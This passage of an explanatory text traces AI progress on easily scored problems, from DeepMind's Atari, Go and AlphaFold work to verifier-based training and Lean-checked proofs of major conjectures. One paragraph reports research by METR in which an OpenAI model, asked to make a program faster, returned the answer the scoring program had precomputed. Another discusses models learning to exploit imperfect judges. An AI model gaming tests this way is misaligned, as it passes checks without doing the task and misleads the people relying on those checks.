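DeepMind's first well-known result came three years later. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network to play games from the Atari 2600, a home console popular around 1980. They chose Atari because the games had complicated visuals and varied tasks designed to be hard for people. They wanted one program that could learn many games without game-specific instructions. The network received the screen's pixels, changes in the score, a signal when the game ended and a list of possible joystick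 actions.

The method was *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. The network estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. If the estimates are right, they satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over what might happen next.

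In the game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose moving left earns nothing immediately but leads to a situation where the best action is worth 10 points. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, moving left is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10, or 9. If the network had estimated 5, training shifts its estimate toward 9. Nobody has to tell the program whether moving left was a good idea, because it learns this from the points it eventually scores. Tesauro's backgammon program had learned in much the same way, and the DeepMind team took it as a starting point.

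Even though the games had built-in scores, Mnih and colleagues had to decide what the program should maximize. Some games award points by the thousand and others one at a time, which made it hard to use the same settings for all of them. So during training, they counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1. They acknowledged that this could hurt performance, since the program could no longer tell a large reward from a small one.

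DeepMind tested its network on seven Atari games, and it beat all earlier learning methods on six and a human expert on three. Even an investor who knew nothing about neural networks could see that the program was winning at Breakout. According to *Know when to fold ’em* (Kahn, 2020), the Atari work helped bring DeepMind to the attention of large technology companies, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million.

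Other Atari games remained difficult for years. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to do many things correctly before scoring any points, so a program that starts by pressing buttons at random almost never gets a reward to learn from. The game's score is as crisp as Breakout's, but a beginner can learn much less from it. Minsky had described this difficulty in 1961. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, got better results by starting some practice games from positions that human players had reached. Researchers eventually found ways around the problem, and *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success across 57 Atari games to 2020.

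### Why Go came next

Atari games came with a simulator and a score. Go, in which two players place stones on a board to surround territory, also had both. Its search space, with about $10^{170}$ possible positions, was one that earlier programs could not handle.

In *AlphaGo*, Hassabis (2016) called games "the perfect platform" for developing and testing algorithms quickly. He hoped to use the same methods later for problems such as climate modeling and disease. He wrote this in January 2016, two months before DeepMind's program AlphaGo played one of the world's strongest Go players. He had therefore given two of his reasons for choosing games, fast testing and practice for more important problems, before DeepMind's successes in science.

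Hassabis gave a fuller list of reasons in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Demis Hassabis* (2022). Games have scores or at least winners, so rewards are easy to specify. Researchers can see whether a new idea has helped, run millions of games at once, and test the finished program against the best human players. His view that games were a large part of why DeepMind had progressed so quickly is a first-hand account of the progress effect.

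Hassabis also knew games very well. He wrote his first AI program, for the board game Othello, at about 12, was a chess master by 13, and later designed video games for a living. He hired engineers he knew from the games industry. As with Shannon's choice of chess, the qualities of the problem were only part of the reason he chose games. Someone with a different childhood might have chosen another problem that met the same requirements.

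AlphaGo had two main neural networks. A *policy network* suggested promising moves, and a *value network* estimated who would win from a given position. The team first trained AlphaGo on 30 million moves from games between human experts, until it could predict the expert's next move 57% of the time, compared with the previous record of 44%. Copying experts would not necessarily make AlphaGo better than them, so it then played thousands of games against itself and adjusted its networks according to who won. During a game, the networks let it concentrate on a few plausible moves instead of trying every legal move.

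AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a move, now called Move 37, that surprised experts and turned out to be strong. The result of a game doesn't depend on whether experts like the moves, so AlphaGo could win with a move that human judges might have rated poorly.

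DeepMind then removed most of what it had told the program about Go, and AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. Its successor, AlphaZero, could also learn chess and the Japanese game shogi, starting from the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program that it beat, examined 70 million. Deep Blue had examined 200 million. A later program, MuZero, learned the rules for itself.

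These results partly answer McCarthy's complaint that computer chess had produced only fast fruit flies. Hassabis remembers being more impressed by Kasparov than by Deep Blue in 1997, because Kasparov could also speak several languages and ride a bicycle, while Deep Blue could not play tic-tac-toe. Like IBM, DeepMind measured success by winning, but it wanted to win with a method it could use on other problems. In 2016 it was still unclear whether it had such a method, since every game it had mastered had a perfect simulator.

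### "We can solve protein folding"

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. A biologist who knows the shape can, for example, look for a pocket where a drug might attach. Laboratories can work out shapes by making a crystal of the protein and firing X-rays at it, but this takes about 12 months and $120,000 per protein, according to an estimate Kahn cites. By 2020 scientists knew of more than 200 million proteins but had determined the shapes of fewer than 200,000.

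In 1972 the chemist Christian Anfinsen suggested that a protein's sequence of amino acids should be enough to determine its shape. If so, a computer might be able to predict the shape from the sequence. But a typical protein could take perhaps $10^{300}$ shapes, and trying them at random would take longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins fold within milliseconds, a contrast known as *Levinthal's paradox*.

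On March 13, 2016, during the match against Lee Sedol, a film crew recorded Hassabis walking through Seoul with David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team. "I'm telling you, we can solve protein folding," Hassabis said. He added that he had thought so before but was now certain.

The remark shows confidence and ambition, but it doesn't mention data or objectives. Hassabis later said in Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved* that protein folding had been on his list of problems for AI since the 1990s, and that his biologist friends kept talking about it. In 2009 he came across Foldit, an online game in which people with no training in biology earned points for folding proteins into plausible shapes. Some of their structures were better than those from computer programs. Foldit may have helped him see protein folding as a problem with a score, although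 that is a guess.

The team first tried reinforcement learning, which it had used for Go. This didn't work well because a protein has no opponent, so the program could not improve by playing against itself. The team switched to *supervised learning*, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. The examples came from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of structures that biologists had determined over several decades.

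Hassabis's three tests describe the protein folding project well, but he probably didn't use them to choose it. If he had applied them as a checklist in 2016, he would presumably have known beforehand whether he was relying on data or a simulator. It seems more likely that he had wanted to solve protein folding for a long time, that the success with Go convinced him it was time to try, and that the team discovered afterward which of the requirements it could meet.

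The data were barely sufficient. Hassabis puts the number of known structures at about 150,000 in the *Daedalus* interview and about 170,000 in the Nobel lecture. To get more training data, the team had an early version of its program predict more structures and added the most confident predictions. At $120,000 each, 170,000 structures would have cost about $20 billion. DeepMind could check its predictions against known answers because thousands of biologists had spent decades, and a great deal of public money, determining protein structures for other reasons.

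Hassabis gives minimizing a system's free energy as an example of an objective in nature, and Anfinsen thought that a protein settles into the shape with the least free energy. But DeepMind's AlphaFold learned mainly by matching structures that laboratories had already determined. This objective was much more convenient, since nobody had to calculate the energy of every shape correctly. AlphaFold could also learn to predict a protein's final shape without modeling how it folds.

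### A contest with hidden answers

Biologists had also built a good test. In 1994 John Moult, a biologist at the University of Maryland, started the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years. The organizers ask laboratories that have worked out a new protein structure to keep it secret for a while. They give contestants the protein's sequence, then compare the predictions with the laboratory's result. CASP is an unusually strict form of the common task framework because the answers may not exist anywhere until shortly before the contest.

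The main score is the *global distance test total score*, or GDT_TS. A program lays the predicted structure over the real one as closely as it can. It then counts how many *residues*, the amino acids in the chain, are near their correct positions:

$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

$P_1$ is the percentage of residues within 1 angstrom of the right place, and $P_2$, $P_4$ and $P_8$ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 angstroms. An angstrom is a ten-billionth of a meter, a little less than the width of a typical atom. If 60% of the residues are within 1 angstrom, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is (60 + 80 + 95 + 100)/4, or 83.75. Moult regards scores of about 90 or more as comparable to laboratory results.

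The choice of formula can change which prediction ranks higher. Suppose that one prediction places 95% of a protein within half an angstrom but misplaces the other 5%, a loose end, by 30 angstroms. A second prediction misplaces every residue by 5 angstroms. By root-mean-square error, the measure that Netflix used, the second prediction is better, with an error of 5 angstroms against about 6.7. By GDT_TS, the first scores 95 and the second only 25. A biologist would nearly always prefer the first, so in this case GDT_TS, the less familiar formula, is closer to what people want. GDT_TS also gives partial credit, so teams could see progress long before anyone had an entirely correct structure.

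DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018. AlphaFold made the best prediction for 25 of the 43 hardest targets, while the next team did so for three. Some earlier programs had predicted whether two amino acids were touching. AlphaFold predicted how far apart they were, which gave the network more information than a yes or no. A separate program then assembled a structure from the predicted distances and angles.

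AlphaFold won the contest, but it was not very useful. Its median score in the hardest category was about 59, and it matched laboratory accuracy for only about three of the contest's 104 targets. "We didn't just want to be the best at this according to CASP," John Jumper, who went on to lead the team, told Kahn. The team kept working because GDT_TS, unlike a ranking, has a fixed point, around 90, at which laboratory scientists could start to rely on the predictions.

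DeepMind tried to improve the first version for about six months, then started again with a different design. Hassabis recalls that the new program did worse than the old one for another six months to a year. He alternates between pushing a team for better results and letting it try strange ideas, and he expects scores to fall during the second phase. Lotfi and colleagues worry that researchers abandon ideas too early. DeepMind avoided this, but it had a parent company that could absorb a loss of £470 million in 2018, and a doctoral student with two years left would have found it harder to wait.

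AlphaFold 2 used a single neural network to predict a protein's finished structure from its sequence. In November 2019 Kathryn Tunyasuvunakool, who prepared the team's tests, ran it on about 50 proteins that had recently entered the data bank. The results were so good she felt sick. She assumed some of the answers had gotten into the training data, but the team spent days looking for the mistake and didn't find one.

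At the 2020 contest AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92 across all targets and 87 on the hardest. Moult was suspicious and asked the biologist Andrei Lupas to try the program on a protein whose structure Lupas had been unable to determine for almost a decade. Lupas went back to his X-ray data with the prediction as a guide and had the structure within half an hour. This is better evidence than a slightly higher score would be, because the program helped with a problem that an expert actually had.

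### What GDT_TS leaves out

CASP's organizers announced that the 50-year-old problem had been solved. Moult was slightly more careful, saying in Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* that it was solved "in some sense".

A program can usually predict the shape of a single protein at rest. GDT_TS compares one prediction with one structure, so it can't measure how a protein moves. Hassabis describes AlphaFold 2's output as a "static snapshot". Proteins often change shape when they interact with another molecule, and biologists usually care most about those interactions. The 2020 contest was mainly about single proteins, and DeepMind later built AlphaFold 3, which predicts how pairs of molecules fit together.

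About 30% of proteins in organisms whose cells have a nucleus may have no fixed shape, at least when they are not attached to another molecule. These proteins have no single correct structure to compare with a prediction, so they are left out of the score, even though many are involved in diseases such as neurodegeneration.

GDT_TS also uses only one atom from each amino acid, so a prediction can get the chain right and still misplace the side groups that a drug would touch. Although people call the task the protein-folding problem, entrants did not have to predict how a protein folds. A program could score 100 without giving any of the intermediate steps or explaining why proteins fold so quickly.

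AlphaFold has still proved useful to biologists. DeepMind has released predictions for about 200 million proteins, and by late 2024 more than two million researchers had used them. Several groups combined predictions with their own measurements to work out the structure of the nuclear pore complex, a large gateway into the cell's nucleus. AlphaFold 2 also gives a confidence level for each amino acid, because biologists need to know which parts of a prediction to trust. The team added this even though a better confidence estimate would not have raised its GDT_TS.

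### Weather forecasts and new materials

Hassabis's Nobel lecture lists weather forecasting and materials discovery among DeepMind's later projects. Both seem to have clear measures of success, but outsiders have readily accepted only the weather forecasting results.

Meteorologists have decades of records to learn from. They also get a new held-out test every day, since nobody can train a program on tomorrow's weather. For a hurricane, they can measure how far the storm's center was from its predicted position.

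The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, and DeepMind's model had a strong record in that year's hurricane season.

Each season has a limited number of storms, so a few unusual ones can change how a model compares with other models. Even with an accurate forecast of a storm's path, officials deciding whether to evacuate a city still have to weigh the danger of staying against the drawbacks of leaving.

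Weather forecasting also shows how loosely the requirement for a huge combinatorial space can apply. A forecasting model learns from past weather what is likely to happen next, rather than searching through possible storms for the best one, as AlphaGo searches through moves. AlphaFold 2 also produces a structure without a long search. Hassabis would probably reply that training has already narrowed down the possibilities. Even so, good data and a clear objective seem to explain more of these successes than the size of the search space.

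In materials science, the difficulty lay in the objective. In late 2023 DeepMind announced that its program GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals that might be stable, including about 380,000 especially promising ones. The program looked for arrangements of atoms with low energy. A crystal counts as stable if an approximate physical calculation indicates that its atoms could not reach a lower energy by forming a mixture of other known compounds.

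In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, believable and useful. Many resembled known compounds, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce to use in quantity. They also objected to the word "materials", which they think implies that a substance has a use. DeepMind could point out that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals. This suggests that the calculations are often right about stability, but it doesn't show whether the crystals are useful.

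CASP scored predictions against protein structures that laboratories had already determined by experiment. GNoME's count of new materials was based on calculated energies, and a battery maker also wants to know whether a compound is cheap, safe and possible to manufacture. Chemists could therefore agree on how many predictions passed the energy test and still disagree about how many discoveries DeepMind had made.

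### Could a program invent Go?

Hassabis has said for years that games and proteins leave out an important kind of creativity. AlphaGo found a brilliant new move, but in the 2022 podcast he asked whether a program could invent a game as good as Go. He would describe such a game to a human designer as one that takes five minutes to learn and many lifetimes to master, lasts three or four hours, and is beautiful, but he did not know how to specify this to the AI systems of the time.

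Parts of the description are measurable. A program can time a game, and Hassabis imagined software that would play a designer's game millions of times overnight and adjust the rules until the sides were balanced. But a coin toss is also perfectly balanced, and nobody would spend a lifetime on it. A system that maximized only the measurable parts could easily produce a game no one wanted to play.

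In the 2026 interview he applied the same idea to science. He said that asking the right question is the hardest part, and that current systems had not shown they could pose a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about prime numbers. A proof checker can't help judge whether a conjecture is meaningful, because it can only decide whether a proof is correct. Mathematicians needed many years to appreciate how much depended on Riemann's question.

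Hassabis suggested testing for this ability by training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it came up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Like CASP, this test would have an answer that the contestant had not seen. But it would reward only ideas that people already recognize as great. If a system proposed an equally good theory that nobody had thought of, the judges would again have to argue about its merits.

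The mayor's housing memo does even worse on the same tests. Kahn notes that the idea of winning may not apply to many real-world problems. There are also few comparable cities to learn from and no simulator that economists trust. Even with a perfect simulator showing who gained and lost under each policy, someone would still have to decide whose gains should count for more.

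## Why did so many record results of 2025 and 2026 come from mathematics and code?

Mathematics and programming meet all three of Hassabis's tests. There are endless possible proofs and programs, people have published millions of them for a language model to learn from, and a computer can often check the result. In 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the leading university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's AI system Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

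A company can use an automatic checker to train a model and then to pick out correct answers when the trained model works on a new problem.

### Learning from eight attempts

Companies first train a language model to predict text, after which it can solve some problems some of the time. Many then use *reinforcement learning with automatic checking*. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program adjusts the model to make the correct answers more likely.

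Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The average reward is 2/8, or 0.25. A correct attempt scored 0.75 above the average, so training pushes its probability up with a strength of 0.75. A wrong attempt scored 0.25 below the average, so training pushes its probability down with a strength of 0.25. In general, training moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar{r})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid q)$$

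Here $a_i$ is one of $n$ attempts at problem $q$, $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward. The model produces that attempt with probability $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid q)$, and $\nabla_\theta \log$ gives the change in parameters that raises this probability fastest.

Nobody has to show the model a correct solution or point out where it went wrong. If trying a small case first makes success more likely, that habit will appear more often in the successful attempts, and over thousands of problems the model will learn it.

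The model learns nothing if all eight attempts fail, because every reward then equals the average. When each attempt has a 25% chance of success, eight attempts include both a success and a failure about 90% of the time, compared with less than 8% of the time when the chance is 1%. DeepMind's Atari programs had the same trouble with Montezuma's Revenge.

A crisp metric alone was not enough to produce these results. Computer scientists have had programs for checking formal proofs since the late 1960s, but AI systems could learn little from them while nearly every proof attempt failed. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer recall in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that five years earlier all AI systems still struggled with simple word problems for schoolchildren.

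Once models could solve some problems, this kind of training worked very well. In an early example, *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) trained a language model mainly by checking its final answers to mathematics problems and running its programs against tests. The model's accuracy on a US high-school competition whose answers are whole numbers rose from 15.6% to 71%.

### How exact does a checker have to be?

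A trained model can attempt a hard problem thousands of times, and its users can keep whatever passes the checker. This works only if the checker rarely passes a wrong answer. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 attempts are right, and that the checker accepts all of them but also accepts 10% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 10 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. If $p$ is the share of attempts that are right and $f$ is the share of wrong attempts that the checker accepts, the share of accepted answers that are right is

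$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

A checker that accepted only one wrong answer in 1,000 would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct to 91%. But if only one attempt in a million were right, the same checker would leave that share at about 0.1%. Harder problems therefore need more exact checkers, which gives mathematics a big advantage because proofs can be checked very exactly.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that carries out such a search. The user supplies a starting program and an *evaluator*, which is code that runs any program and returns a score. A language model suggests changes, the evaluator scores the results, and the best programs become the basis for more changes. The system found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on work from 1969. Its main limitation,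 according to the paper, is that it needs an automated evaluator.

AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, searches for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. It learned by attempting millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean. Faulty translations did little harm because they were still definite statements that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a separate geometry program solved another, together earning a silver medalist's score. Other companies soon built similar systems. According to the timeline on Lean's website, one of them, AxiomProver, solved 8 of 12 problems in the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

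Software tests are less exact than Lean. A program can pass its tests and still fail in cases the tests don't cover, and a model may even find a way to pass them without doing the task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes asking an OpenAI model to make a program faster. The model instead found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, and returned that. Programmers can close such loopholes when they find them, so tests are still good enough for a great deal of training.

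### Is a checker necessary?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a short 2001 essay, *Verification, the Key to AI*, that an AI system can build up and maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself. He contrasted game-playing programs, which can test a move by searching through the moves that could follow, with large hand-built collections of facts, which people have to keep correcting because the machine can't check whether an entry is true.

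Wei's "verifier's law" is narrower because it covers only training. Wei lists five things that help: agreement on what is correct, fast checking, the ability to check many answers at once, little noise, and a score that can rank imperfect answers. Lean provides all but the last, because it rejects a nearly complete proof just as it rejects nonsense. The success of Lean-based training suggests that a graded score is useful but not essential, provided the model sometimes succeeds outright.

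If Sutton and Wei are right, training should be much harder where there is no checker. Companies have tried to get around this by using another language model as the judge, often with a checklist, or *rubric*. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote a checklist for each medical or scientific question, based on a reference answer. A judge model then compared new answers with the checklist, and the reward was the weighted share of items met. An answer that satisfied items worth 7 points out of 10 would earn 0.7.

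Training on grades that a model assigned using a checklist raised scores on HealthBench, a test made of medical conversations, by up to 31% compared with training on a judge's overall mark. But HealthBench also grades answers with a model and a checklist, so part of the gain may come from getting better at satisfying checklists.

A more serious problem is that a judge becomes less reliable as a model trains against it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using one large model as a stand-in for human opinion and training other models to imitate its judgments. When they then trained a language model to score well with one of these imitations, its score from the imitation kept rising, but its score from the original model rose for a while and then fell. A judge that accepts 10% of wrong answers at the start will therefore accept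 more of them as training continues, because the model learns which wrong answers get through. For this reason, DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as a judge.

Training with imperfect judges has still been very useful. OpenAI made the original ChatGPT partly by training against a model of people's preferences, which worked better than a strict reading of Sutton would suggest. But a company has to stop such training before the judge's mistakes start making the model worse, and it can train against Lean for much longer.

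### What a Lean check establishes

Mathematicians do not have to read a Lean proof to trust it, but Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains what they have to check instead. The most important thing is that the theorem in the code is the theorem people care about. The post gives this attempt at Fermat's last theorem, in which all the variables are natural numbers:

$$\forall\, a, b, c, n: \quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

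In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean would reject any proof of it, but a less obvious mistake in a formal statement could turn a hard theorem into an easy one.

Someone also has to run the code and confirm that it compiles without errors, which can take a very large computer. Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and one person who tried to compile it ran out of memory and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. The theorem at the end of the code must also match the intended statement exactly. Finally, the checking software has to be sound, and Lean's developers had to deal with a soundness bug in 2026.

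A theorem's statement is harder to check in some subjects than in others. In a recent Lean proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, the theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of one important family of these groups. People can therefore agree that Lean accepts a proof but disagree about what the theorem means.

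### The Riemann hypothesis

The *Riemann zeta function* is a formula whose *zeros*, the inputs at which it equals 0, determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros whose position was in doubt lie on a single line. If so, the standard estimate of the number of primes below $x$ is off by at most roughly $\sqrt{x}$.

In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved a weaker version, in which the error is at most roughly $x^{7/8}$. For $x = 10^{16}$, that allows an error of about $10^{14}$, while the full hypothesis allows only about $10^{8}$. Leech and colleagues note that the weaker theorem takes nine lines to state in Lean, which leaves little room for a misleading definition.

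On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, a library of expert-vetted Lean definitions and theorems. It came from the project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so the system that proved the hypothesis did not write the statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, two programs confirmed that it proved exactly this statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

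*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) contains a detailed log of one such effort. All 175,187 files compiled, and a checker written independently in another programming language accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran these checks with an Anthropic program, but this is not a concern because many others have repeated them.

Nobody could have read 17 million lines in a day, yet the result was beyond reasonable dispute within about 24 hours, even though the checker was far less capable than the system it checked. This is the visibility effect at its strongest, since nobody could confirm the merits of a housing memo that quickly.

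### The Unique Games Conjecture

OpenAI's October release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists as number 102. The conjecture is about a puzzle in which you color the points of a network. Every link has a rule that pairs each color at one end with exactly one color at the other, and the goal is to satisfy as many rules as possible. The conjecture is that for any small number $\varepsilon$, with enough colors, it is *NP-hard* to distinguish networks where some coloring satisfies at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the rules from networks where no coloring satisfies more than a share $\varepsilon$. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nearly all experts think no fast method exists.

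The result settles how well computers can do on many practical problems. One example is dividing the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more, unless all the problems in that large class turn out to be easy.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the release includes a Lean version of the proof. Until recently this would have been unusual. A blog post in Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that researchers had formalized few theorems in the field because a formal proof is probably many times longer than the human one. The extra length matters much less when an AI system can write the formal proof.

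### The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

In 1982, Michael Freedman settled which four-dimensional spaces can be stretched and bent into a four-dimensional sphere, but only for transformations that may leave creases. The smooth version of the Poincaré conjecture says that whenever such a transformation exists, a smooth one exists too. In papers dated December 4, 2026, an OpenAI model disproved it by constructing "exotic" spheres that no smooth transformation can turn into the ordinary one.

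The papers give two proofs that use different mathematics. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, was delighted that one of them relies on "lasagna modules", a tool Morrison had helped invent. That proof did not yet have a Lean version, so Morrison set up a public project to write one and invited people to use their AI systems on it. The other proof does have a Lean version, and according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), a separate build report records that Lean accepted its central theorem. That theorem states that at least one exotic sphere exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many such spheres, and human readers still need to check that claim.

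### Proofs that people grade

Some of AI's recent successes in mathematics came without Lean. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their proofs in English, and human graders gave each system 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Experts could grade the proofs reliably because they were short and the problems had known solutions. Research papers are harder to grade because they can run to hundreds of pages and the grader has no answer key.

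OpenAI's October release, which contained 722 papers on 372 open problems, shows how the two kinds of checking combine. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. By October 10 the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. According to the Xena post, about 290 results had Lean code, but in around 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For one famous conjecture in algebra, the main theorem in the Lean code was only a corollary in the paper, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

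All three withdrawn papers lacked Lean code, and they failed because of a sign error. This is only weak evidence that Lean works, because about 55% of all the papers lacked Lean code. Even if withdrawals had nothing to do with Lean, all three would have come from that group about one time in six. A better reason to trust Lean is that it checks every step, including every sign.

The model produced these results after trying about 4,000 problems, so it failed on more than 90% of them. If OpenAI had relied on a checker that accepted a tenth of the failures, roughly half of its list would have been wrong. The number of withdrawals was still three in mid-November. Some errors may not have been found yet, but OpenAI's process for selecting the papers without Lean proofs seems to be far more accurate than such a checker.

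Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many cases. Most were general proofs, and some contained ideas that impressed specialists. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favorite techniques in "deeply creative" solutions to two largely unrelated problems.

### Why 25 Fields medalists objected

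AI companies chose mathematics deliberately. Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* says the industry has committed extraordinary resources to proving theorems because it sees this as a step toward general reasoning. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) says the company tests its models on open research problems while developing them, and that one such test led to the disproof of a well-known geometry conjecture in May. Companies picked mathematics partly because they expected checking to make progress fast, so the effect of their choice on the record results is hard to separate from the effect of checking itself.

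On September 11, 2026, a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the field's best-known prize, published a protest titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object that companies use such problems as a benchmark, while for mathematicians solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

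They argue that solving a famous problem used to require new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until they could go into a textbook. Students learned the field along the way, often by working on smaller problems. A solution was therefore good evidence that understanding had improved, but it no longer is if a machine can produce it without anyone going through this process. The signatories also fear that a flood of results will discourage the people who do this slow work, and that rushed announcements will fail to credit earlier research.

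This resembles Netflix's use of rating accuracy as a proxy for good recommendations, except that nobody at Netflix would have minded losing the proxy. By September 16 more than 7,200 people had signed the declaration. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) later added that mathematicians had not asked for this work. It also accused OpenAI of disregarding an advisory group that had told companies not to test their unreleased models on advanced problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits the same group with advice on how to publish the results, promises to fund workshops on understanding them, and defends the testing as necessary for building better scientific tools.

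Some of the best replies come from mathematicians. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that there is a crisis and that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. But Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, argues that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end. A solved problem is therefore not a proxy for what these mathematicians value most.

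Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians already rely on theorems whose proofs they have never worked through, and that some human proofs are too long for any one person to understand in full. A machine's proof gives them a new fact to build on, and they can choose which proofs are worth understanding. He also considers it a discovery if a celebrated problem turns out to be easy for a machine.

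Open problems are also unusually good tests of a model's ability, because a model can't have memorized a solution that nobody has found. A famous conjecture therefore works like a held-out test set that cannot leak. Companies would find it hard to get equally convincing evidence from exam questions.

These replies make a good case for solving the problems, but they don't fully answer the worry about what happens to mathematicians. Nguyen expects "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what the machines produce, and somebody will have to train and pay them. M. Levent Doğan, writing alongside Nguyen, blames the profession as well as the companies. Universities have long hired and promoted people by counting papers, so it would be strange to object when machines are used to produce papers efficiently.

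A person can fully accept a proof without understanding it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but calls that belief "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied the proof himself.

As a practical remedy, Sanderson (2026) suggests in *If math is more than proof* that a new and compelling "motivated explanation" should earn the kind of academic credit mathematicians have given to proofs of open problems. Hiring committees would then have to judge which explanations are compelling, and they could not use Lean to decide.

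## Are AI systems weaker where success is hard to score, or only less well measured?

AI has few demonstrated successes in work that is hard to score, such as writing the motivated explanations that Sanderson wants universities to reward. The progress effect could explain this, since the systems may be worse at such work, but the visibility effect could too, since they may already be good at it and nobody has measured how good.

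Researchers can test whether AI systems are weaker at hard-to-score work by having people judge it carefully, then comparing the systems' results with those of human experts or with the systems' own results on work that a program can score. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026. Their results are hard to interpret because hard-to-score work also tends to be long and messy and to come with few written instructions, any of which could make it harder for an AI system.

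### The same code, judged by tests and by people

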